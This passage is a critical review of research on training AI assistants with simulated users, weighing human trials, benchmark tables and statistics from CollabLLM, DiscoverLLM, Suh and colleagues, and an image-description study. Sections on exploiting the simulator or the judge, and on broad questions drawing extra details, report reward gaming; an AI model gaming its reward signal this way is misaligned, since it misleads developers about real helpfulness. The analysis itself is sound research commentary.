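Participants' comments were consistent with this. People praised the initial model for doing what they asked, but one said it agreed with nearly everything and "There was no discussion". Users of the trained assistant liked that it focused on one part of a story at a time and asked questions, which made one person think of things "you never thought of". Ratings of the initial model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while those of the other two assistants rose. This suggests that questions and suggestions can help keep a long conversation useful.

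One person complained that the trained assistant knew too little about a recent sporting event and asked for information they had already given. Wu and colleagues add that its writing could be bland and take extra effort to personalise. But on the project's website, *CollabLLM* (2025), they quote a participant who felt that the assistant's questions had reduced the editing needed to make a review personal. These comments were selected, so they don't show which experience was more common.

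The trial's setup also suited an assistant that asks questions. Before the conversation, participants had to answer at least six questions about their topic, such as who the detective in their story was and what flaws the detective had. They were then told to share these notes gradually instead of pasting them in, and to make a genuine effort to engage with the assistant, for example by answering its questions.

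This design was reasonable because people often have rough ideas before they write, and crowd workers who want to finish quickly might otherwise type very little. But it made participants resemble the simulated user, who also had the answers ready, revealed them bit by bit and followed instructions to respond. The trial shows how people rate the assistant when they are prepared and cooperative. It can't show whether enough ordinary users would answer the questions to make asking them worthwhile.

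### Should writers grade their own documents?

No independent reader graded the documents. The simulated tests scored documents by their similarity to a target article, but the real participants had no target article, and the researchers didn't replace it with another independent measure of quality. The trial measured only participants' experience and the time they took, so it doesn't test whether the small gain in document quality from the simulations carried over to real users.

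There is a reasonable case for relying on the writers' judgment. If the assistant's job is to help people express their intentions, the author is the best judge of whether it succeeded, because only the author knows what they were trying to say. A story or a blog post has no correct version, and an outside reader might prefer a polished personal statement that gets the person's motives wrong.

That case is strongest for private or expressive writing. A personal statement usually has to persuade a selection committee, and a blog post has to interest people who weren't part of the conversation. Authors can't easily judge whether their text will do this, especially after working on it for 20 minutes. The participants also had less at stake than most authors, because they were writing for a paid task and could invent the person in their personal statement.

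Working with an assistant may also change how writers judge the resulting document. Park and Kim (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, collected ratings after every turn from 302 people who wrote with a language model. The collaboration generally lowered people's confidence in their own ability and raised their trust in the model. A writer might therefore rate a document highly partly because they have become less willing to question what the model wrote. Park and Kim didn't study assistants trained on simulated users, so it is unknown whether an assistant that asks questions would reduce or increase this effect.

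Even sincere ratings from writers may not be sensitive enough to detect a small improvement. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a study by some of the same researchers, used almost the same writing task with nine assistants, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and other much larger models. Apart from two small models that did worse, all the assistants received similar ratings for both the interaction and the document. When two people used the same assistant for the same topic, their document ratings differed 74.2% of the time, and by more than one point 42.5% of the time. Each person produced a different document, so some of this disagreement reflects real differences in quality. But if such ratings barely separate a small model from a much larger one, a gain of 0.12 points is hard to interpret. It could be noise, or it could understate a real improvement because most ratings are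 already near the top of the scale.

Independent grading would have provided a second kind of evidence, though it wouldn't necessarily have found a larger gain. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) varied how flattering the assistant was in a writing experiment and detected no difference in the quality of the final texts.

### Later tests of the same idea

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, object that CollabLLM's simulated user already knows what it wants. Many writers don't, and asking them what tone they would like doesn't help. DiscoverLLM's simulated user has a tree of wishes that run from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. It can express only the wishes it has discovered so far. It discovers a more specific one when the assistant suggests it or shows a draft that contains it, and sometimes after seeing several near misses. The assistant's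 reward is the number of newly discovered wishes, minus a penalty for long replies.

CollabLLM was slightly worse than its initial model at discovering these simulated users' wishes. It averaged 42.4 out of 100, compared with 44.7 for the initial model, because it often asked questions that the users couldn't answer. This cross-simulator test shows that the benefit of asking depends on whether users know the answer, but it doesn't show how many real writers know it.

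Kim and colleagues also repeated CollabLLM's own document test, with the simulated user designed as Wu and colleagues had described, and the gains largely disappeared. CollabLLM scored 21.4 for similarity to the target and 48 for interactivity, compared with 23.9 and 46 for the initial model. A prompted version of the initial model did worse than CollabLLM on both, scoring 19.2 and 43. The repeat used 50 articles, calculated similarity differently and came from researchers with a competing method, so it doesn't prove the original results wrong. But interactivity rose from 46 to 92 in the original test and by only two points in this similar one, so the original gain probably depended heavily on details such as the choice of judge.

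Their trial with people followed CollabLLM's protocol, in which participants had at least eight exchanges with the assistant and gave a rating after every three. Seventy-five people wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a prompted version of it, or with a version trained on the new simulated users. Participants chose a topic but didn't prepare notes, so they were closer to people who start with only a vague idea.

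Of the people who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8, compared with 80% for the initial model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained assistant led the initial model by one person. Participants also rated their final texts higher with the trained assistant and spent less time on them, though again only the writers judged the results. Some found that the trained assistant anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming or complained that it removed an idea they had only asked it to adjust. Kim and colleagues conclude that the trial "confirmed that simulated improvements transfer to real users", which is too strong for groups of this size.

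Kim and colleagues checked all 75 conversations for cases in which someone reversed an earlier preference, such as asking for rhyme after choosing free verse, and found only four. A simulated user whose wishes become more specific but never change may therefore approximate a real writer fairly well on short tasks like these, although people could change their minds more often on longer projects.

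Neither trial compared assistants trained with different simulated users. Suh and colleagues later adapted the CollabLLM protocol to do that.

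## Why did gains reach people with one simulated user and vanish with another?

Suh and colleagues trained the same assistant several times, each time with a different simulated user, and had people compare the resulting assistants. Training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages produced a detectable gain, but training with a role-playing simulator did not.

### One assistant and four simulated users

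Every assistant in the main experiment started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Each trained in roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, with the same judges, scoring instructions and learning algorithm. All four simulators came from one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so none started with more general ability than the others.

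The basic role-playing simulator, whose instructions came from CollabLLM, wrote all the user's messages from a short summary of the user's goal. Another version opened each conversation with a real WildChat user's message and wrote the rest itself. A third version added a randomly chosen persona to the real opening, such as a person in a hurry, a careless typist, or someone who asks side questions that the assistant can't answer.

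The fine-tuned simulator learned to write users' messages from 268,636 WildChat conversations, and it started from real opening messages. The trial with people included only the assistants trained on this simulator and on the basic role-playing one. Because the two simulators differed both in where their opening messages came from and in how they continued the conversation, the trial can't separate the effects of those differences.

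### What 283 people preferred

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The writing tasks and the preparation followed CollabLLM's trial, but each person had at least five exchanges with two unnamed assistants. Both assistants answered every message, side by side. The participant chose the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

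| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator vs initial model | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs initial model | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

The advantage of the fine-tuned simulator is clear but modest. With ties counted as half a win, people still preferred the untrained model's reply about 42 times in 100. The result for role-playing doesn't rule out a small benefit, since its interval reaches almost 55%.

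Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but they tended to prefer another assistant when they wanted something short or in a strict format. They said the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator wrote complete, tidy drafts, but they often found it stiff and its drafts too full of bullet points. The initial model was concise, though some people noticed that it lost track of earlier details.

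The study measured participants' experience. Nobody graded the finished texts, and most probably contained contributions from both assistants. The format also puts an assistant that asks questions at a disadvantage, because a participant may prefer the other assistant's immediate draft. If the participant chooses the question and answers it, both assistants see the answer and can use it equally well.

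### Real opening messages did part of the work

Suh and colleagues used only automatic tests on the assistants trained with the other two simulators. Their main benchmark, WildBench, consists of 1,024 real WildChat conversations kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three language models that had no part in the training check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

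| Simulated user in training | Requirements satisfied | Wins against initial model |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the assistant's score by 10.4 points. Basic role-playing raised it by 2.5 points, adding real people's opening messages raised it by another 3.0, and adding personas raised it by another 1.1. The benefit of personas on this benchmark could be due to chance, because the assistant trained with them beat the one trained with real openings alone in 51.0% of conversations, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Most of the improvement from these two additions came from the real openings.

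People in the trial tried only the weakest of the three role-playing designs. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the basic role-playing simulator 63.9% of the time, and the one trained with the persona-based simulator 58.5% of the time. If people's preferences followed the same pattern, fine-tuning's advantage over the best role-playing simulator would be smaller than the trial's 57.3% suggests.

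Using a larger model as the role-playing simulator helped little. With personas and a newer 32-billion-parameter model, the assistant satisfied 59.2% of requirements, within the margin of error of the original 57.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version beat a 14-billion-parameter version of the same generation, 53.3% to 46.7%, but only just outside the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Only the step from 14 to 32 billion made a clear difference.

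Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user. *OdysSim* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer-service conversations. Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-4, two leading models trained heavily as assistants, were among the weakest at behaving like real customers.

Each of these scores comes from a single training run, and the margins of error don't include variation between runs. Repeating the four main conditions with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant gave the same order, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the ranking. A more serious concern is that WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator both draw on WildChat, which may favour an assistant trained on simulations of the same population of users.

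Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It read part of a real WildChat conversation, wrote the next reply, and earned a reward for that reply alone. On WildBench it satisfied 61.0% of requirements, almost the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than all three assistants trained with role-playing simulators. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. Over whole simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained without a simulator. People never tried the assistant trained without a simulator, so it is unknown whether they would notice the difference. This matters to developers who already have many real conversations, because training on single replies is simpler.

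Practice with simulated users apparently taught the model to respond better to people without making it better at solving problems. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with basic role-playing by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but didn't differ significantly from it in mathematics or programming. It was also more specific, clearer and more culturally sensitive than the initial model, but its numerical accuracy, code correctness and adherence to length and format requirements didn't change significantly. The trial with people covered the kind of task where the benchmark gap was widest, so it would be risky to expect 58% for a spreadsheet or a debugging session.

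### How the assistants did with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later WildChat conversations with newer ChatGPT models, that none of the assistants had trained with. The same judges that had supplied the reward scored these conversations from 0 to 100.

| Tested with | Initial model | Trained: basic role-playing | Trained: real openings | Trained: personas | Trained: fine-tuned |
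|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested each assistant only with its own training simulator would see scores of 88.5, 86.8, 83.8 and 82.5, going from the basic role-playing simulator to the fine-tuned one. This is the reverse of the order on WildBench. The scores fall because the simulators get harder to satisfy, not because the assistants get worse. Shi and colleagues found in 2019 that success on the training simulator hardly predicted how people would judge restaurant systems, and the problem is at least as serious here. Averaging each assistant's scores across the simulators instead gives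 the same order as WildBench.

The assistant trained with basic role-playing gained 20.0 points over the initial model on its own simulator and 12.0 on the fine-tuned one. It kept 60% of its gain, which supports a milder conclusion than Suh and colleagues' statement that assistants trained on role-playing simulators "fail to generalize" to other simulators. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator gained between 20 and 25 points on every simulator. Cross-simulator testing therefore correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer, but it also predicted a substantial improvement from role-playing that tests with people didn't detect.

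### Were the simulated users too cooperative?

The most common explanation is that role-playing simulators are too easy to deal with. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes it as a drift back to the role of assistant, which leads to long, polite messages full of explanation. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in customer service, where people and simulators had the same tasks. These are the shares of messages with each feature:

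| Feature of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A real customer wrote "This is ridiculous" and demanded to know why the company couldn't waive the fees, whereas a simulated customer in a similar position would typically offer an email address. When GPT-5.1 simulated customers' feedback by filling in their questionnaire for the same conversations, its overall ratings were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task.

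An assistant trained with such users seldom has to interpret a three-word message or recover from an angry reply. This could explain why its habits suit simulated users better than real ones. But Zhou and colleagues didn't train an assistant, so their data can't confirm it.

"Too cooperative" also doesn't describe every role-playing simulator, because some complain too often. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, checked whether simulated users complained at the same points in WildChat conversations as the real users had. A role-playing version of Google's small Gemma3-4B model complained at only 42% of those points, compared with 59% for a fine-tuned version. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model behind Suh's role-playing simulators, complained at 73% of them, but only 38% of its complaints fell where the real user had complained.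 Real users had complained in 37% of all the messages tested, so the model's complaints were barely related to theirs, and an assistant can learn little from complaints that don't depend on what it did wrong. The instructions differed from Suh's, so the model may have behaved differently in that experiment.

Predictability is a separate problem, because a simulated user can be difficult in the same way every time. The evidence that variety helps comes mainly from the cross-simulator test, where adding personas raised the assistant's score by 2.1 points on each of the two fine-tuned simulators. That gain is well outside the margin of error, unlike the effect of personas on WildBench. But personas don't necessarily make a simulator more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers, the model's overall similarity to people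 fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a set of 50 tasks, although some of its habits became more human.

Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of simulator realism with the performance of the resulting assistants. Simulators whose messages resembled real ones in meaning and length, and that ended conversations at the right time, tended to produce better assistants. Resemblance in average word length and capitalisation had no such relationship. The two types of simulator differed most in ending conversations, which role-playing simulators almost never did. These patterns are suggestive at best because they come from only a handful of simulators, but they fit the principle that a simulator's flaws matter when they change what the assistant should do.

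Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee realism either. UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator that Naous, Laban and colleagues introduced in 2025, used essentially the same method and the same WildChat data as Suh's. But in the customer-service tasks it resembled people less than GPT-4o did, scoring 62.0 overall to GPT-4o's 71.2. Its messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details as real customers' messages did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh's result is evidence for simulators trained on the kind of conversation the assistant will have, and may not extend to fine-tuned simulators in general.

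### Do errors build up over a conversation?

A simulator's small errors at each turn can add up to a large error by the end of a conversation. Suppose a real user has a 10% chance at each turn of writing something unlike anything in the simulated conversations. Over five turns, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the assistant responds badly, it has to continue from its own bad reply, which makes the next message even less familiar.

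To look for this effect, Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained by role-playing with real openings. When the role-playing simulator played the user, both assistants scored about the same in long conversations as in short ones. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both did worse in longer conversations, but the assistant trained by role-playing declined much faster. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but it could also have a simpler cause. The fine-tuned simulator was familiar to one assistant and new to the other, and long conversations may contain harder requests.

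People's preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow in later turns. However, each turn provides only about 90 choices per pair, so the margin of error is around 10 points. The two assistants also always shared the same history, so neither was affected more than the other by its own earlier mistakes. Any growth in the gap must come from how well each assistant handles a long conversation, regardless of which one wrote the earlier replies. A trial in which each person stays with one assistant could show a larger effect or no effect.

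The fine-tuned simulator can go wrong too. It was trained on people's responses to ChatGPT, and as training changes the assistant, the simulator has to respond to replies unlike any in its data. It sometimes repeated its previous message, and the researchers had to make it try again. They suggest starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and continuing for only a turn or two. Errors would then have fewer turns to build up, but the assistant would also have less chance to learn that a question asked now can help later.

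### Exploiting the simulator or the judge

The flight-booking system that wasted turns on confirmations in 2005 is a clear case of exploiting a simulator, because the researchers could see both the flaw and the behaviour that took advantage of it. Suh's evidence is less direct. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator lost 40% of its gain when tested with the fine-tuned one, so part of what it had learned was useful only with the original simulator. But no one has identified a specific behaviour that exploited the simulator, and a harmless habit that doesn't help with other users would produce the same numbers.

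The remaining 60% of the gain is harder to explain, because it persisted when the simulator changed but brought no detectable benefit with people. One possible reason is that the judges stayed the same. If the assistant had learned to produce what those two language models rate highly, its score would stay high with any simulated user. On WildBench, where other judges checked specific requirements, the same assistant improved by only 2.5 points. The scales and tasks differ, so these figures can't show how much of the gain was real, but they are consistent with participants' descriptions of polished drafts with too many bullet points.

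Judge exploitation can't by itself explain why one trained assistant beat the other, since both had the same judges, but its effect may have depended on the simulator. The basic role-playing simulator was easy to satisfy, and an assistant that already scores 88 out of 100 can improve mainly by adjusting its style to the judges. With a more demanding simulated user, an assistant has more room to improve its score by actually helping. Nobody has tested this explanation. Doing so would require training assistants with every combination of several judges and several simulators.

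The choice of judge can have a large effect. In experiments by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues that used a role-playing simulator, replacing a 14-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family lowered the trained assistant's WildBench score from 39.8% to 32.5%. With the larger judge, replacing that simulator with a fine-tuned one raised the score by only 0.8 points.

### Newer simulators, still without people

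That study, from October 2026, was designed to remove the separate judge. Before each message, its simulated user produces a hidden evaluation: a thought about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note on whether to complain. The rating can serve as the reward. The simulator learned to do this from real WildChat messages, but the users had never recorded such evaluations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from what each person wrote next.

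| Simulated user in training | Source of reward | WildBench requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Judge | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, hidden evaluations | Judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, hidden evaluations | Simulated user's rating | 41.4% |

The new method's clearest advantage is that it needs less than half the computation. The gaps between simulators are much smaller than in Suh's experiment, where a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant of the same type scored 37.8% after practice with a role-playing simulator given real openings and 42.9% after practice with the fine-tuned simulator. One likely reason for the smaller gaps is that the newer study's conversations all began with a real message and had at most three exchanges instead of five, so a role-playing simulator had less opportunity to drift from realistic behaviour.

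No person used the trained assistants in this study. It used human judgements only to check the simulator's ratings, on 909 conversations that participants in SimulatorArena had already rated. The 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with 0.24 for role-playing. With the 27-billion-parameter version, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. A correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, so an assistant could raise the simulated rating considerably without pleasing real users.

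Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, took the same approach to tasks that involve using software tools. They trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 difficult habits found in them, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify. Assistants that practised with it averaged 29.5 points with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for assistants that had practised with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and they did better with each of the nine. This suggests that even a leading 2026 model isn't the best practice partner when it only plays a role. But the test users were again all simulated, and Suh's trial shows that such a gain can disappear with people.

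### Does the null result contradict CollabLLM?

CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and the 201 writers in its trial appeared to benefit. Suh and colleagues copied CollabLLM's instructions for the simulated user and modelled their trial on its trial, so their failure to find the same benefit seems to contradict the earlier result.

The two results are closer than they seem. CollabLLM's documents were rated 0.12 points higher on average than those of the better baseline. If individual ratings are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a random document from the trained assistant has about a 53% chance of a higher rating than a random one from the baseline (Φ(0.12/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). That is inside Suh's interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. CollabLLM's headline figure, a 17.6-point increase in the share of ratings that were 9 or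 10, would correspond to a win rate of about 59%, but with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Both trials are therefore compatible with either a small benefit from role-playing or no benefit.

If there is a real difference, the reward is a plausible cause. Wu and colleagues rewarded similarity to a target document and interactivity, and penalised length. Suh's judges gave a single score for helpfulness, with no penalty for length, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Some of Suh's participants chose the initial model because it was more direct. CollabLLM's clearest practical benefit, a saving of about two minutes, couldn't have appeared in Suh's trial because everyone had to read both assistants' replies. CollabLLM was also trained on writing documents, while Suh's assistants were trained on all kinds of WildChat requests.

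Model size explains less of the difference. CollabLLM had 8 billion parameters and Suh's assistant had 3 billion, but the smaller model improved when trained with the fine-tuned simulator, so it could learn something people valued. A larger model might learn more from a poor simulator, or it might already have the skills that the training would teach. Neither trial can settle this, and both used models far weaker than the assistants most people use now.

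Both groups of participants were paid online workers who had made notes on their topic before starting. One group came from Mechanical Turk and the other from Prolific, but nothing in the results suggests that this caused the different outcomes.

The way people gave their judgements probably matters more. Paired choices are better at detecting small differences, because the same person sees both replies and it doesn't matter how generously that person rates. That should have made a benefit from role-playing easier to find. But Suh's participants judged each reply as soon as it appeared, and they needed to complete only five exchanges. In CollabLLM's trial, ratings of the initial model dropped between the sixth and ninth exchanges. To measure whether CollabLLM's questions help later, each person has to use one assistant until the task is finished.

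## Did people get closer to what they wanted when the assistant had practised asking questions?

Unlike the writing trials, the study by M R and colleagues gave people a target that the result could be checked against. Each person saw a photograph, worked with a single assistant until they chose to stop, and received a generated image, which software compared with the photograph. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers had trained to ask questions before any image was generated.

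### Hiding details on purpose

The training material came from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions written by people. A language model split each description into at least 20 details and weighted each from 0 to 1 by how much it mattered to the picture. A program then hid 1 to 15 of them, picking important ones more often, and another language model turned the rest into a short request.

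One of the photographs shows a road sign. The request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole and two birds on a light pole, but leaves out eight details, including the horse and buggy drawn on the sign, the blue sky and a tree.

The simulated user, played by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, has the full description. Its instructions are to answer only what the assistant asks, to give one detail at a time, and to say it has no preference where the description is silent. If a question is completely open, it replies "Ask me about one specific thing." After the last answer, the assistant writes a full description for the image generator. The researchers call the share of the missing value that this description contains the recovered utility:

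u = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums run over the hidden details, where wᵢ is the weight of detail i and cᵢ is 1 if the final description contains it and 0 if not. Suppose the assistant recovers the horse and buggy (weight 0.9), the sky (0.7) and the tree (0.5). The eight weights add up to 5.4, so u = 2.1/5.4, or about 0.39. In training, the researchers counted every detail equally, which gives 3/8, or 0.375. The weighted and unweighted scores ranked the assistants in the same order in every test.

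### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer lets the assistant produce something better than it could have produced by guessing. In symbols, the value of asking question a after conversation h is

V(a | h) = Eₒ[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here o is the user's answer, y is the description the assistant writes, and U(y) is how much that description is worth to the user. The first term is the highest value the assistant can expect to achieve once it has the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The second is the highest value it can expect to achieve now.

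The road sign example shows how to calculate a question's value, using invented probabilities. Each of the eight details is worth 0.125. If the assistant would guess a blue sky 60% of the time without asking, a question about the sky is worth 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. If it would guess a horse and buggy only 2% of the time, asking what is on the sign is worth 0.125 × 0.98, or about 0.12. Both values halve if the user answers only half the time.

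Training doesn't need to calculate the value of each question. If the assistant makes good use of what it hears, the values of its questions add up to the expected recovery at the end minus what it could have recovered by guessing at the start. The questions can't change that starting figure, so rewarding the final recovery also rewards the questions that led to it.

Neither formula penalises the assistant for taking up the user's time. During training, the assistant also asked one question for every hidden detail unless the user stopped first, so it practised choosing what to ask but not deciding whether a question was worth the user's time.

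### From 28% to 78% in simulation

The researchers tested the assistant on 78 photographs that they had kept out of training, with a simulated user who answered everything.

| Hidden details recovered | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The improvement came from the assistant's questions, since the first row shows that training didn't make it better at guessing. Each photograph had about eight or nine hidden details, so the untrained assistant recovered roughly one extra detail from eight or nine questions, and the trained one recovered five or six.

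An assistant could also score well by getting round the simulated user's rules, for instance with broad questions that draw out several details at once. To check, the researchers had a language model examine 667 answers. The assistant had asked specifically for 18% of the details in them, and for 81% it had only named the topic, such as the background. The simulated user volunteered the other 1% without any question on the subject. Despite the one-detail rule, 31% of the answers gave away two or more hidden details. M R and colleagues conclude that the assistant largely earned its score by asking, which seems fair. But it had also learned that asking about a whole area of the picture works better than asking about one object, and the simulated user revealed somewhat more in reply to such questions than its instructions allowed.

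If the assistant chose when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered less. In the trial with people, the participants decided when to stop.

### Seventy-six people and a photograph

The researchers registered their plan before the trial, though they later lowered the minimum time for a valid session from 30 to 25 minutes, which affected three people. Each of the 76 participants did six rounds, three with each assistant in random order, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, they wrote a request for the photograph in front of them, then answered up to 15 questions, one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. They were told that a bonus depended on how close their images came to the photographs.

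To measure the benefit of the conversation, the researchers generated one image from the person's original request and another from the assistant's final description. The model Gemini Embedding 2 turned each image, and the photograph, into a long list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ. The first row of the table shows how much closer the image from the final description was to the photograph than the image from the original request was.

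| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |

People got closer to the photograph with the trained assistant, in less time and with fewer questions. The comparison is a fair test of the training because both assistants had the same instructions and interface.

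The paper's main estimate of the advantage is larger, at 0.0141, because it compares rounds with the same number of answers. That adjustment is open to question because the assistant influenced how many questions people answered. People who answered four questions from one assistant may have been more patient, or less satisfied so far, than those who answered four from the other. The unadjusted difference of 0.0075 reflects what people actually received and is also statistically significant, with a margin of error from roughly 0.001 to 0.014.

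The trained assistant's advantage wasn't significant in rounds where people answered no questions or only one. It was significant where they answered three to five, on this measure and on three others that compared the texts and images in different ways. This pattern is consistent with the questions causing the improvement, but there were few rounds at each number of answers, and people chose how many questions to answer. Someone who answers only one question before asking for their picture may not notice any benefit from the training.

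The time saving came entirely from people stopping sooner. When the researchers compared rounds with the same number of answers, the difference was two seconds. Each exchange with the trained assistant took about 95 words, compared with 40 with the untrained one. People replied in full sentences to the trained assistant's questions, such as "What specific elements should be included in the scene composition", but needed only a word or two for the untrained assistant's, such as "What color are the lanterns?"

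M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, the smaller number of questions is a benefit. But a request to describe the whole background takes more work to answer than a question about lanterns, and some people may have stopped because they were tired of writing. A satisfaction question after each round could have helped separate these explanations, but the study had only an optional comment box at the end.

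The trial didn't include an untrained assistant instructed to ask broad questions about each part of the picture, though CollabLLM's trial did include a prompted baseline. Given how the questions were worded, it's easy to imagine a two-line instruction producing some of the same gain. The trial also didn't include a larger model or an assistant trained with a different simulated user. It shows that training improved this small model, but not that training was the easiest way to improve it, or which features of the simulated user mattered.

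### Would anyone notice the difference?

An improvement of 0.0075 in cosine similarity is hard to interpret because the measure has no natural unit and nobody asked people whether they could see the difference.

By the paper's statistics, the choice of assistant accounts for only 0.8% of the variation in image gains between rounds, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. If the gains are roughly normally distributed, a random round with the trained assistant had a larger gain than a random round with the untrained one about 55% of the time (Φ(0.18/√2)). That chance could be higher for the same person and photograph, because some of the variation comes from differences between people and between photographs.

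In simulation, the trained assistant's advantage on the same measure was about 0.053. Real people got between a seventh and a quarter of that advantage, depending on whether one uses the plain or the adjusted difference. This shortfall could have arisen even if the questions suited people. The simulated requests were one to three sentences long and left out details by design. Half of the participants' own requests had 74 words or more, so there was less missing detail for the assistant to ask about. Participants also gave it fewer chances to ask, answering three questions in a typical round.

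Human judges would have made the result easier to interpret. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), people also tried to reproduce a picture, by writing and rewriting prompts for ten image generators, and other people rated the attempts. The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They judged a person's fifth attempt closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A figure like that for the two assistants in M R's trial would be much more informative than a cosine.

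Generating more images would also have helped, because the same description produces a different picture each time and M R's group generated only one per description. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 1,893 people, described in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They generated ten images for every prompt, averaged the scores, and checked their results with a second similarity measure that agrees better with human judgement. Their experiment also provides some support for asking people instead of guessing, because when GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts to add detail without telling them, it removed 58% of the improvement gained from a newer image generator.

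The participants could also look at the target throughout, so they always knew the answer to the assistant's questions and never had reason to change their minds. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may have no opinion about the background until they see one, and may be glad to leave it to the assistant. Asking such a person about the background has little value under the paper's formula, because the answer wouldn't change what counts as a good result.

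### Why practice with impatient users didn't help

The researchers trained a second assistant with simulated users who might stop answering at any point. If B is the largest number of questions, the chance that such a user stops after b questions or fewer is

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

An impatient simulated user who is asked eight questions has a 35% chance (0.5^1.5) of stopping by the fourth and an 18% chance of answering them all. The researchers expected the assistant trained with impatient users to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. But when they tested both assistants on impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the assistant trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. They therefore used the assistant trained with patient users in the trial with people.

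One likely reason is that users' impatience hardly changed which questions were best. The reward counted every hidden detail equally, and a typical answer revealed about one of them. If most questions are worth about the same, their order doesn't matter much, and an assistant that asks good questions throughout also works well for someone who leaves early. Impatience would matter more if one question were worth five others, or if asking at all could drive users away, as in the invented example where asking helps only when enough users answer.

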